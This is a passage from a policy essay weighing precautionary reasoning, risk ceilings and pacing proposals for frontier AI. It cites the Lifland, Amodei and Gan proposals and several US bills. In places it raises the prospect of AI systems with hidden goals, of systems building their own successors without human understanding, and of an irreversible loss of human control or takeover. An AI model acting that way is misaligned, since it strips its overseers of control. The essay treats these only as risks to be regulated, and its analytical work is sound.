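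AI plausibly meets two of the conditions. The probabilities are unreliable, since expert estimates of the risk differ by a factor of more than a hundred, although Sunstein would point out that people can often put bounds on them. One possible outcome, everyone's death, is unacceptable, and enough leading researchers fear it for the threat to count as realistic.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Never building guarantees a score of 1, while a successful launch is worth 35. Some people would be content with an ordinary lifespan and care little about gaining more, but it would be strange to assume that everyone would.

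Less is at stake if people can pause until they know whether building is safe. Suppose ten years of research would reveal the true state for certain, and people would then build only if building was safe. This plan scores 1 in state A and 27 in states B and C, so its worst outcome is as good as that of never building. Its only disadvantage compared with building now is the risk of dying during the pause. That risk depends heavily on a person's age and health, as the table shows. For everyone except the healthy 20-year-old, the table uses a constant death rate that matches the person's average remaining life without the technology.

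| Person | Chance of surviving a ten-year pause | Expected share of the benefit lost if the technology was safe all along |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy 20-year-old | 99% | 1% |
| Average person in the example (40 years left) | 78% | 22% |
| Older person with 9 years left | 33% | 67% |
| Patient with 2 years left | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The 20-year-old gives up so little that Gardiner's principle supports the pause. The patient gives up almost everything, and the pause guarantees an early death, which may seem no more acceptable than a catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the principle applies only if the guaranteed minimum is acceptable. It therefore doesn't apply for the old and the seriously ill, and a government can't use Gardiner's conditions to choose between them and the young. On the impersonal view, a ten-year pause gives up almost nothing, so the condition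 about gains is easy to meet.

The result also depends on the research being reliable. If it could miss a danger, the worst outcome of pausing would again be that everyone dies, and maximin would favor never building. Gardiner could avoid this by treating a very small chance of error as unrealistic, but he would have to decide how small the chance must be.

### Proportion, ruin and catastrophe

The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with paralysis by requiring precautions to be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also count against it. It is efficient if it costs the least of the consistent ones. To apply these tests, people choose a safety target and define harm as missing it. They then require as little evidence of a threat as they can while keeping the advice consistent.

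If harm in the example means a large number of deaths, waiting ten years is inconsistent, because 22% of people die during the wait. If harm means a risk of extinction above 5%, both waiting and never building are consistent, and waiting gives up far less. Steel's version can therefore support a pause without supporting a permanent ban. But this result depends mostly on the 5% target. A target of zero would leave only never building, and a target of 20% would allow building now. Under this definition, people who die during the wait don't count towards the harm. Their deaths matter only when choosing among options that meet the target, unless somebody changes the target.

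Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and three co-authors proposed a different limit in 2014. They would reserve the principle for ruin, meaning harm that can spread through a whole system and leave it unable to recover, and would use ordinary risk management for local harms. Their main argument is that even a small risk of ruin becomes a large one if it is taken repeatedly. A civilisation that runs a 1% risk of ruin every year has only about a 5% chance of lasting 300 years, and ruin would wipe out whatever it had gained before then. Restricting the principle to ruin avoids the paralysis that Sunstein described, because deaths from disease, terrible as they are, don't end civilisation.

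Extinction from AI fits their definition at least as well as genetically modified crops, their main example. But the argument about repetition can also favor building superintelligence. If other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year, their cumulative risk reaches 5% after about 51 years. Someone who believed superintelligence would remove those dangers could accept a single 5% risk from building it to reduce the total risk of ruin. Sunstein also sees a reason for caution in the history of arguments for planning for the worst. He thinks two of their earlier examples, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

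Sunstein supports precaution in some cases. In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. Under this principle, regulators should leave a large margin of safety, but achieve it as cheaply as they can. In *‘We simply do not know’*, he suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Under maximin, one would choose the first, but that makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal.

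By this test, never building is a poor choice for people alive today, because it improves the worst outcome from 0 to 1 and gives up as much as 34. Waiting looks better, for nearly the same reason as under minimax regret. Neither rule takes into account how much more likely state C is than state B.

Sunstein also worries about the number of possible catastrophes. A society that spent heavily on preventing them all might have nothing left to deal with a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening. He still concludes that strong protection against AI catastrophe is reasonable if the probabilities are unknown and waiting for more information would be unwise, even though people may take too many precautions.

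### Is precaution already the law?

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because of the risk of extinction. Their argument has four steps:

- The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, and it covers threats to human life as well as to the environment.
- AI may cause serious and irreversible damage, and disagreement among scientists is no excuse for ignoring this.
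- The principle requires states to act and doesn't merely allow them to. In 2011, for example, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring seabed mining must take precautions when there are "plausible indications of potential risks".
- The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people in other countries.

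Precaution may not be a general principle of law. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as one. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that, in general international law, the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues cite both, but give more weight to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to European court decisions on public health. These treaties and decisions are good evidence that the principle has spread beyond the environment, though extending it to AI would be a further step.

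They also acknowledge a weaker reading, under which the principle justifies restrictions without requiring them. A country that restricted dangerous AI products could still use this reading to defend itself in a trade dispute. The stronger idea that precaution shifts the burden of proof has less legal support. The International Court of Justice declined to accept it in 2010, in a case between Argentina and Uruguay about pulp mills.

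The right to life may be a better basis for the argument, because human rights treaties already protect it. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee advised that states can violate this right by failing to address reasonably foreseeable threats, even if nobody dies. But it endorsed the precautionary approach specifically for environmental dangers. When Torres Strait Islanders complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas, the committee considered threats 10 to 15 years away, but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life.

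The committee's list of threats to life also includes AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. A patient could therefore use the same right to argue against delaying a technology that might provide a cure, so Sunstein's objection applies to the legal duty too.

Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would do little to settle how fast AI should be developed. Under European human rights law, states must license and supervise dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues leave open what form AI regulation should take. A government could license and inspect AI companies and still let them build immediately.

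### Big bang, low bar

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues for a more modest principle, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on present risks. Price thinks that people should care about both, and that the editors could not have had enough expertise to dismiss the warnings of leading AI researchers with the confidence that such a large risk requires.

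This follows from expected value. If a precaution costs c and would prevent a loss of D, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above c/D. Suppose a safety programme costs as much as saving 1,000 lives in some other way. If the danger threatens 8,000 people, the programme is worth funding at a probability above one in eight. If it threatens eight billion, the threshold falls to one in eight million. With no limit on D, the threshold could fall low enough to justify paying Pascal's mugger, so people who use Price's principle also need a test of whether a threat is plausible.

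Price goes further and suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. His slogan doesn't support this limit, because a one-in-10-million risk may be worth investigating, but people might reasonably accept a larger one if the benefits are big enough.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik thinks that expected value already provides all the caution people need. He criticises the popular idea that people should assume the worst until they have proof of safety. Suppose early studies suggest that one pesticide is very likely to cause cancer but find no such sign for another. Anyone who assumed the worst about both would spend as much on controlling the second as the first. It would be better to assign even rough probabilities, perhaps 90% and 40%.

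Tomasik still favors developing transformative technologies slowly, partly for the reason Bostrom gives in *Astronomical Waste*, that people could enjoy a successful technology for billions of years, so there is no hurry. He adds that if the technology goes wrong, the suffering could last indefinitely. Like Bostrom's argument, his case is much weaker for someone who counts only existing people.

People may also want more caution than expected value provides. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two possible reasons, ambiguity aversion and risk avoidance. Maxmin expected utility and risk-weighted expected utility already allow for these attitudes. Both are more precise than most versions of the precautionary principle, which, Buchak notes, critics have called vague and poorly justified.

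### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is more useful as a rule about who bears the burden of proof. On the night before the *Challenger* space shuttle exploded in 1986, engineers who had worked on its booster rockets argued for hours that the seals could fail in the cold. As Price recounts, NASA officials challenged their advice, and the engineers' own managers then overruled them. If the burden had been on the people who wanted to launch, they would have had to show that the seals would work below freezing.

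Reversing the burden of proof usually means that developers must meet some agreed standard before they go ahead, instead of opponents having to meet one to stop them. Critics sometimes assume it means demanding absolute proof of safety, which nobody could provide. Toxicologists already use similarly cautious assumptions. When they have only animal studies, they typically divide the dose that seems safe by 100 to set a limit for humans, and they can replace that limit when better evidence arrives.

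The rule also affects how much evidence there is. A company has a reason not to look for problems if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, but a reason to investigate if it must demonstrate safety first. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version partly because it makes firms research the risks of their products. This seems especially relevant to AI, since the companies that build the most capable systems can study them more closely than anyone else.

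An expected-value maximiser can support this as a procedure, because in the three-state example a two-year pause to find out the true state scored higher than building now. A company that needed permission to build would have to do that research, while one that was free to build immediately might never do it.

The burden can be too heavy, though. As with a pause that might never end, even a fairly small chance that the developers of a safe system could never satisfy the regulator would cancel the advantage. Dividing the burden could reduce this danger. Opponents would first have to give some evidence that the technology could do serious or irreversible harm, and only then would its developers have to provide evidence that it was safe. That would stop people from blocking a technology with a far-fetched story, but regulators would still have to decide what evidence of safety is good enough.

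## Ceilings on the probability of catastrophe

A regulator could define what counts as safe enough by setting a risk ceiling, which is a fixed upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that an activity may carry. People who use a ceiling reject every option whose risk exceeds it, however large the option's benefits, and then choose the remaining option with the highest expected value.

In the three-state example, building now carries a 20% risk, waiting ten years carries 5%, and never building carries none. A 10% ceiling rules out building now, and waiting then beats never building by 25.65 to 1. A 1% ceiling rules out waiting as well, which leaves only never building.

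A longer wait could meet the 1% ceiling if safety work kept reducing the risk, which it can't do in state A. The table instead assumes that the risk falls smoothly from 20% to 5% over ten years, as in the earlier version, and then keeps falling at the same rate. It shows how long people would have to wait under each ceiling and the expected value for those alive today.

| Ceiling | Wait | Expected value |
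|---|---|---|
| None (best delay) | 2 years | 28.3 |
| 10% | 5 years | 27.9 |
| 1% | 22 years | 20.6 |
| 0.1% | 38 years | 14.1 |

People alive today lose almost nothing under the 10% ceiling but half of what they could have had under the 0.1% ceiling. The strict ceilings look much better on the impersonal view, where delay does little harm.

### Reactors and species

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set safety goals for reactors in 1986. One goal is that accidents at a plant should add no more than a tenth of 1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face. That comes to about one in two million a year. The commission also uses a benchmark of one accident that damages the reactor core in every 10,000 years of operation. The benchmark applies to each reactor, so a country with 100 reactors that each just met it could expect such an accident about once a century.

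Conservation has a similar rule. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a "safe minimum standard", which means protecting enough of a species and its habitat for it to survive, without first calculating what the species is worth. Richard Bishop, another economist, later allowed an exception where the cost to society is unacceptably large. The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 had no exception for cost, and in 1978 the Supreme Court relied on the Act to stop a nearly finished dam in Tennessee that threatened a small fish, the snail darter. In response, Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions. When the committee refused to exempt the dam, Congress passed a law exempting it.

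### Four ways to slow down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means" when people call for pacing AI, and fears that policymakers will reach for a flawed version if nobody works out a good one. Lifland and colleagues, who write for a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, have been more specific than most. Their four options for the US government are:

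- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on serving customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (70% in their example) and for safety research (25%). Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so that they couldn't secretly use it to build stronger models.
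- A limit on the models that companies may use for AI research, such as only those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A risk ceiling, with independent assessors estimating each company's risk. The example is less than 1% existential risk per company per month.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the pause and work towards the ceiling, which they consider the best option if the government can run it well. The other options restrict computing power or research whether or not either is dangerous. Under a ceiling, a company could continue its work by switching to an algorithm that was safer but ten times less efficient. Lifland and colleagues also warn that judgments of risk are subjective, which makes a ceiling easier for a malicious or incompetent government to misuse.

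### What 1% a month adds up to

If a company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in each month, its chance of causing one within n months is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 11.4% over a year and 16.5% over 18 months. For three companies with independent risks, the total over a year is 30.4%. They would pass the 20% risk of building now in less than eight months. With six companies the yearly total would be 51.5%, because the cap applies to each company and not to all of them together.

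These figures assume that the risk is independent across companies and months. If all three companies relied on the same flawed safety method, they would tend to fail together, and the total for the year could be closer to 11.4%. Assessors might also give a model a 1% risk because they aren't sure whether it has hidden goals. If a month of use would reveal whether it does, a second month with the same model would add much less risk. But each new model brings new uncertainty, and the proposal is meant for a period when new models arrive quickly.

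A regulator could avoid the problem by limiting the total risk. To keep the combined risk from three companies below 5% over 18 months, each would have to stay below about 0.1% a month, a tenth of the proposed cap. Such a limit violates the independence axiom, because whether a particular risk is allowed depends on how much risk people already face. This does not seem like a mistake when the same people would die in either catastrophe.

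### Amodei's principles

In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for AI legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next generation. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding, while still letting companies use AI for routine research tasks.

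Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports most of this but thinks it is too weak. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, a 60–90 day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Anthropic has also put off a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Lifland estimates that this six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continued. All these estimates are medians with wide ranges.

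Lifland and Amodei disagree more about how much delay is needed. Amodei thinks people can make the risks very small, and rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and that this would require an international agreement because the US lead over China is far shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts the risks can be made small without arguing for it. A strict ceiling would amount to a long halt if Lifland is right about the time needed, but careful companies could meet it with a modest delay if Amodei is right.

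Amodei would also let the government block the training or release of models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe is one way to define "unacceptable". An earlier draft bill from Anthropic instead set a threshold for the size of the harm. *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the bill would have applied only to models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A regulator would also need to know how probable the harm must be, because a one-in-a-billion chance of 51 deaths would be a poor reason to block a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

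### The bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
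- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet official safety standards. The government's AI testing centre could also make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into building them, and then keep to those limits.

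The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want emergency powers to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, 18 months of development at full speed is enough to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If those 18 months began on the day the bill passed, AI could already outperform top experts by the time most of the bill's rules took effect.

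To block "dangerous" models, someone must still decide how much danger is too much. A numerical ceiling on the probability of catastrophe would set that threshold, and the limits on growth in the SAFE AI Act could be a way to enforce it.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

Supporters of pacing usually promise that the risk will stay low and that the delay will be short enough to keep rivals from catching up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a regulator can guarantee both. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and no stage may arrive more than 12 months late.

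The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from running an AI model of a given capability and builds up for as long as the model runs. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model and depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how fast it rises. A company that slows down still takes the same steps but spends more months running dangerous models. In this risk model, slowing down therefore tends to increase total risk unless people use the time to make AI safer.

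Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that protects every later model. The hazard in a given month is

λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Both h and k rise with capability, and adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

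Gan sets the ceiling at 4.9% a month in total, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. At full speed, the hazard starts at about 0.5% a month and passes the ceiling after 13 months. By the end, another month at the same hazard would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

The most capable model would have a state hazard about 57 times the ceiling if nobody did any safety research, so safety knowledge has to halve the hazard 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the companies use all their computing power for safety, so they need at least 17.2 months. They have 30 months, made up of 18 months of development and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research were only 57% as productive, the same work would take all 30 months and leave no computing power for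 development. Below that level of productivity, no policy can keep the hazard under the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

In general, the productivity of safety research, as a fraction of the assumed level, has to be at least

a = ln(h₁/c) / (g × T)

where h₁ is the final model's state hazard without protection, c is the ceiling, g is the fastest possible growth of safety knowledge at the assumed productivity, and T is the total time allowed. With Gan's numbers this is 4.05 / (0.236 × 30), or 0.57. Regulators who can't rule out a lower productivity can't guarantee this ceiling and this deadline together, however they write the rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit protects regulators who don't know what a firm has learned, but here nobody knows how much safety a month of research will buy.

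### Learning first

Gan's solution is a policy called learn-then-replay. For the first year, the companies put all their computing power into safety research and train no stronger systems. In the model, their supply of chips quadruples during that year. When they resume, they can follow the original development path exactly one year late, with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety.

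This version keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't settle whether any policy can keep both. The table compares this version with two cheaper ones, and its last two columns use Gan's full productivity assumption.

| Policy | Productivity needed | Customer services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
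| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 13% | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% on safety | 1.08 | 4.7% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% on safety | 1.00 | 4.1% | 8% |

Gan mainly compares the 75% risk at full speed with the 8% risk under the most cautious policy if safety research turns out to be only 69% as productive. The 13% figure also doesn't show when the loss occurs. Customers get no AI services for 30 months and full services afterwards, so the loss over the first two years is 100%.

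Safety research has to start early. A year's pause at the beginning, with the freed computing power used for safety research, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. After about month 16, waiting does more harm than good, because the current model is already very dangerous and little of the danger still lies ahead. Even with the early pause, the monthly risk exceeds the ceiling near the end unless the companies also do more safety research after resuming. A policy can therefore greatly reduce the total risk and still leave the monthly risk above the ceiling.

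Learning first works well only if knowledge from early models also protects later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the most cautious replay needs higher productivity than assumed. Irving expects a "phase shift" beyond human level, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Gan also finds that if safety research became three times as productive with stronger models while early knowledge faded, the best time to begin a year's pause would move from the start to about month nine. Even with that later pause, the probability of catastrophe would exceed the 4.9% ceiling.

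### Whose numbers these are

Five of the model's inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project: the 18 months of development, the 75% risk at full speed, the number of companies, the year a rival would need to catch up, and a guess that a good system of risk assessments would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that guess by treating the system as a one-year pause at the start, and finds that a month of ordinary safety work removes 8.3% of all later hazard. This is the most important number in the model, and nobody has measured it. It depends on one group's opinion of how well a policy would work and on Gan's choice to treat that policy as a pause.

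Many forecasters think the risk is far below 75%. Gan reran the model with risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, with the ceiling falling in proportion to the risk, and found that the productivity needed stayed the same. If the ceiling instead stayed at 4.9% a month and the full-speed risk were 5%, the lowest productivity at which both promises could be possible would drop from 0.57 to about 0.11. A fixed ceiling would therefore be much easier to meet if AI is fairly safe.

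### Choosing the limit

The 1% cap is only an example, and any exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary. As with Steel's safety target, a small change in the figure can change which options are allowed. In the three-state table, lowering the ceiling from 5% to 4.9% rules out waiting and leaves only never building. Nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to justify such a large difference in what is allowed.

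Nuclear regulators made their limit less arbitrary by tying it to risks that people already live with. That standard would be extremely strict for AI. A company that took the full 1% risk every month would impose an 11.4% yearly risk, more than 200,000 times the limit on accidental deaths near a reactor. In the example where the risk falls smoothly, it would take about 93 years to reach one in two million, and roughly 90% of the people now alive would have died by then. The AI Futures Project can propose such a high cap because it thinks the danger without one is much greater. The 1% is a first step down from a 75% risk, and it would be odd to treat it as permanently acceptable.

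Gan shows that a monthly limit guarantees little by itself. Companies that kept the hazard at 4.9% for the full 30 months would have a 77.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risks in the table are much lower because the hazard stays far below the monthly limit for most of that time. A limit on the total risk would solve this problem, but it would have to be small. At the full permitted rate, three companies would reach a 5% total in about a month.

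### Measuring the hazard

Engineers can estimate the risk from a reactor by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts they have tested for decades. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that AI has no comparable method, and that nobody knows even in theory how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Under pressure to continue, assessors would probably approve dangerous models, giving the companies an official endorsement. The post appeared on the AI Futures Project's own blog, less than four months after Lifland and colleagues called a risk ceiling their best guess at the ideal system.

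Experience would do little to correct a bad estimate. If three companies each carried exactly a 1% monthly risk, the chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 70%. If each carried a tenth of that risk, it would be 96%. A quiet year is therefore only weak evidence that the companies are keeping well below the limit, and a catastrophe would provide conclusive evidence too late to prevent it.

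Westover adds that a ceiling could slow companies down too late even if assessors had perfect tests for each release. Someone might steal a nearly finished model, or the methods for building it, and use them carelessly. Westover compares this approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. The objection is strongest against tests that apply only when a company releases a model. A ceiling that covered everything a company did, including its security, would count the risk of theft, though someone would have to estimate that risk. Carlsmith distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development, and a ceiling depends on both.

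Regulators could instead limit something they can check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The government would then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year. They think that is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on a more lasting measure.

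A cap on computing power is easier to enforce than a cap on risk, but regulators who use it don't know how much danger they are allowing. In Gan's model, rules of this kind fix the dates and let the risk vary, while a ceiling fixes the risk, so the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The ceiling causes a delay of 12 months under Gan's assumptions, 25 if safety research is half as productive, and 52 if it is a quarter as productive. The minimum shares for customers and safety always cause a year's delay. But if safety research achieves nothing, they raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer running dangerous models. Making companies use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points.

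### What a ceiling ignores

A ceiling doesn't account for what people lose by staying under it. In the three-state example, a 1% ceiling leads to never building, the outcome that wolajacy fears more than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace replies to such worries that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that a badly designed rule usually causes an unintended slowdown. Her reply is convincing where a ceiling only causes delay. The 10% ceiling lowers the expected value for existing people from 28 to 25.65, while the 1% ceiling deprives them of nearly everything the technology could offer.

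In Gan's scenario, the ceiling and the expected-value rule give the same answer. With the example's payoff of 35 and its death rate, full speed is worth 0.25 × 35 = 8.75 to people alive today, while a year's delay with an 8% risk is worth about 31.4. If the hazard were smaller overall but followed the same pattern, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the full-speed risk was above about 3%, but the ceiling of 4.9% a month would require slowing down only when that risk was above about 5.5%. On these numbers, the ceiling never forces a year's delay that would leave existing people worse off than full speed.

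A ceiling can also rule out every option. Gan notes that if a model already in use has a state hazard above the ceiling, no speed of development, including zero, can satisfy it. People would have to switch the model off or take the least dangerous option available, and the second would mean using a different rule. The same problem arises if a less careful rival would carry on after others stopped and keep the risk above the ceiling.

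### A limit that is harder to argue away

Under the expected-value rule, a large enough benefit can reverse the advice to wait, even if it is as unlikely as the one in the earlier one-in-a-trillion example. A 10% ceiling would still rule out building now, because a larger promised benefit does not lower the 20% risk. A company whose profits depended on the decision would have to argue that the risk is lower, and outside experts could at least examine that claim.

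Companies would then have a reason to push for lower risk estimates. A company whose model is rated at 1.2% a month would only need to persuade the assessor that the true figure is 0.9%, and no test could show which is right. A cap on computing power is harder to manipulate this way because an auditor can check the records. Its weakness is that safety research can be hard to distinguish from work that makes models more capable, so Lifland and colleagues want companies to publish what they do with their safety share.

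Legislators can also lift a ceiling that becomes too burdensome, as Congress did for the dam that threatened the snail darter. This is a reason to prefer a limit that people will still support once they see what they lose under it. In the example where the risk falls smoothly, people alive today lose 0.4 under a 10% ceiling and 7.7 under a 1% ceiling, so they would have a much stronger reason to repeal the stricter one before it had served its purpose.

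## Imposing risk on people who have not agreed

A company could stay under a risk ceiling and still endanger eight billion people who never agreed to the risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a precedent. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, three physicists checked whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in secret. The atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time.

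Some people would say the physicists had no right to take that chance with everyone's lives, however large the expected benefits. Expected value cannot account for this objection because it measures only what happens to people, not whether anyone had the right to do it to them.

### Side constraints

The best-known account of such rights comes from Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what may be done to people that good consequences alone do not lift. Suppose a mob enraged by a crime will go on killing and burning unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. If the authorities' goal is to have as few rights violations as possible, they should punish him. On Nozick's view, they may pursue any goal, but only by means that don't violate anyone's rights.

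People often make a sacrifice now for a larger benefit later, as when they go to the dentist. Nozick argues that this does not justify harming some people to benefit others more, because society is not a person who suffers the harm and then enjoys the benefit. An innocent man killed to benefit others has only one life, and he gets nothing in return for losing it.

A large enough benefit outweighs any finite penalty, but no benefit lifts a side constraint. Suppose we subtract a penalty x in the three-state example whenever the technology kills everyone. Building now scores 28 − 0.20x and waiting scores 25.65 − 0.05x, so waiting is better once x is above about 16, and never building is best once x is above about 490. If success were worth 100 times as much, x would have to be above about 1,600 for waiting to beat building now.

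Nozick says he hopes to avoid the question of whether people may break a side constraint to prevent a "catastrophic moral horror". The question matters here because people with opposite views of superintelligence could both invoke such an exception. Someone who thinks humanity will destroy itself without superintelligence could use it to justify building one, and someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could use it to justify stopping companies by force.

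### When killing is only a possibility

A ban on killing innocent people leaves open which risks of killing them are allowed. If the ban covers every risk, nobody may drive a friend to the airport, because the car might hit a pedestrian. The natural solution is a threshold, such as allowing an act only if the chance that it kills an innocent person is below 0.1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* reports the objection that nobody can explain why the threshold should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

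A more serious problem comes from Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a sniper shoots them first. The sniper may kill a murderer to save the victims but may never kill someone who is endangering others by accident. Suppose that the threshold is 10% and that each skier has an independent 6% chance of being innocent. The sniper may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

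1 − 0.94² = 11.6%

so the sniper may not shoot both. We could avoid this by judging each shot separately. But if the sniper had only one bullet and could hit both skiers with it, the single shot would be over the threshold. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

David Enoch and two co-authors suggested in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each possible victim. Neither skier faces more than a 6% chance of being wrongly killed, so the sniper may shoot both. The philosopher Michael Huemer objected that this rule allows exposing many people to a risk just under the threshold but not exposing one person to a risk just over it. With a 10% threshold, it would allow giving each of 1,000 people a 9% chance of death, which would kill about 90 of them, but forbid giving a single person an 11% chance.

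Counting each victim separately also doesn't help when the same people face repeated risks, as they do with AI. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, a figure he calls his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because the risks would add up, as they do under a monthly ceiling on risk. A limit on each person's total risk would prevent this, but the first companies to build could then use up the allowance before a later company with a safer system needed it.

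Another solution is to cap the value of everything except the constraint. Suppose that saving lives can never add more than 100 to an option's utility, and that killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Then no number of lives saved would justify an option that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number could justify a risk of up to 10%. This keeps most of what people want from a side constraint while still permitting everyday risks such as driving. The usual drawback is that people become absurdly cautious when the value they can already count on is close to the cap.

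### Paying people for the risk

Nozick saw that his natural-rights theory had trouble with risk. In that tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. If imposing an expected harm worth a penny also violates their rights, and a life is worth $10 million, then so does exposing them to a one-in-a-billion chance of death. He doubted that the tradition had any principled way to determine which risks are too high to impose on others.

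Nozick's main alternative to banning a risky act is to allow it with compensation. The person who imposes the risk could pay either those actually harmed or everyone exposed. Nozick thinks compensation can sometimes replace prior consent, especially when negotiating with everyone affected would be impossible or very expensive.

Death is the hardest case, because nobody can compensate the victim afterwards. Nozick suggests that people could sell in advance the right to the compensation their estates would receive if the risky act killed them. A company might buy thousands of these rights, and the sellers would at least enjoy the money while alive. This fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay, collect or enforce the compensation, so the right to it would be worthless from the start.

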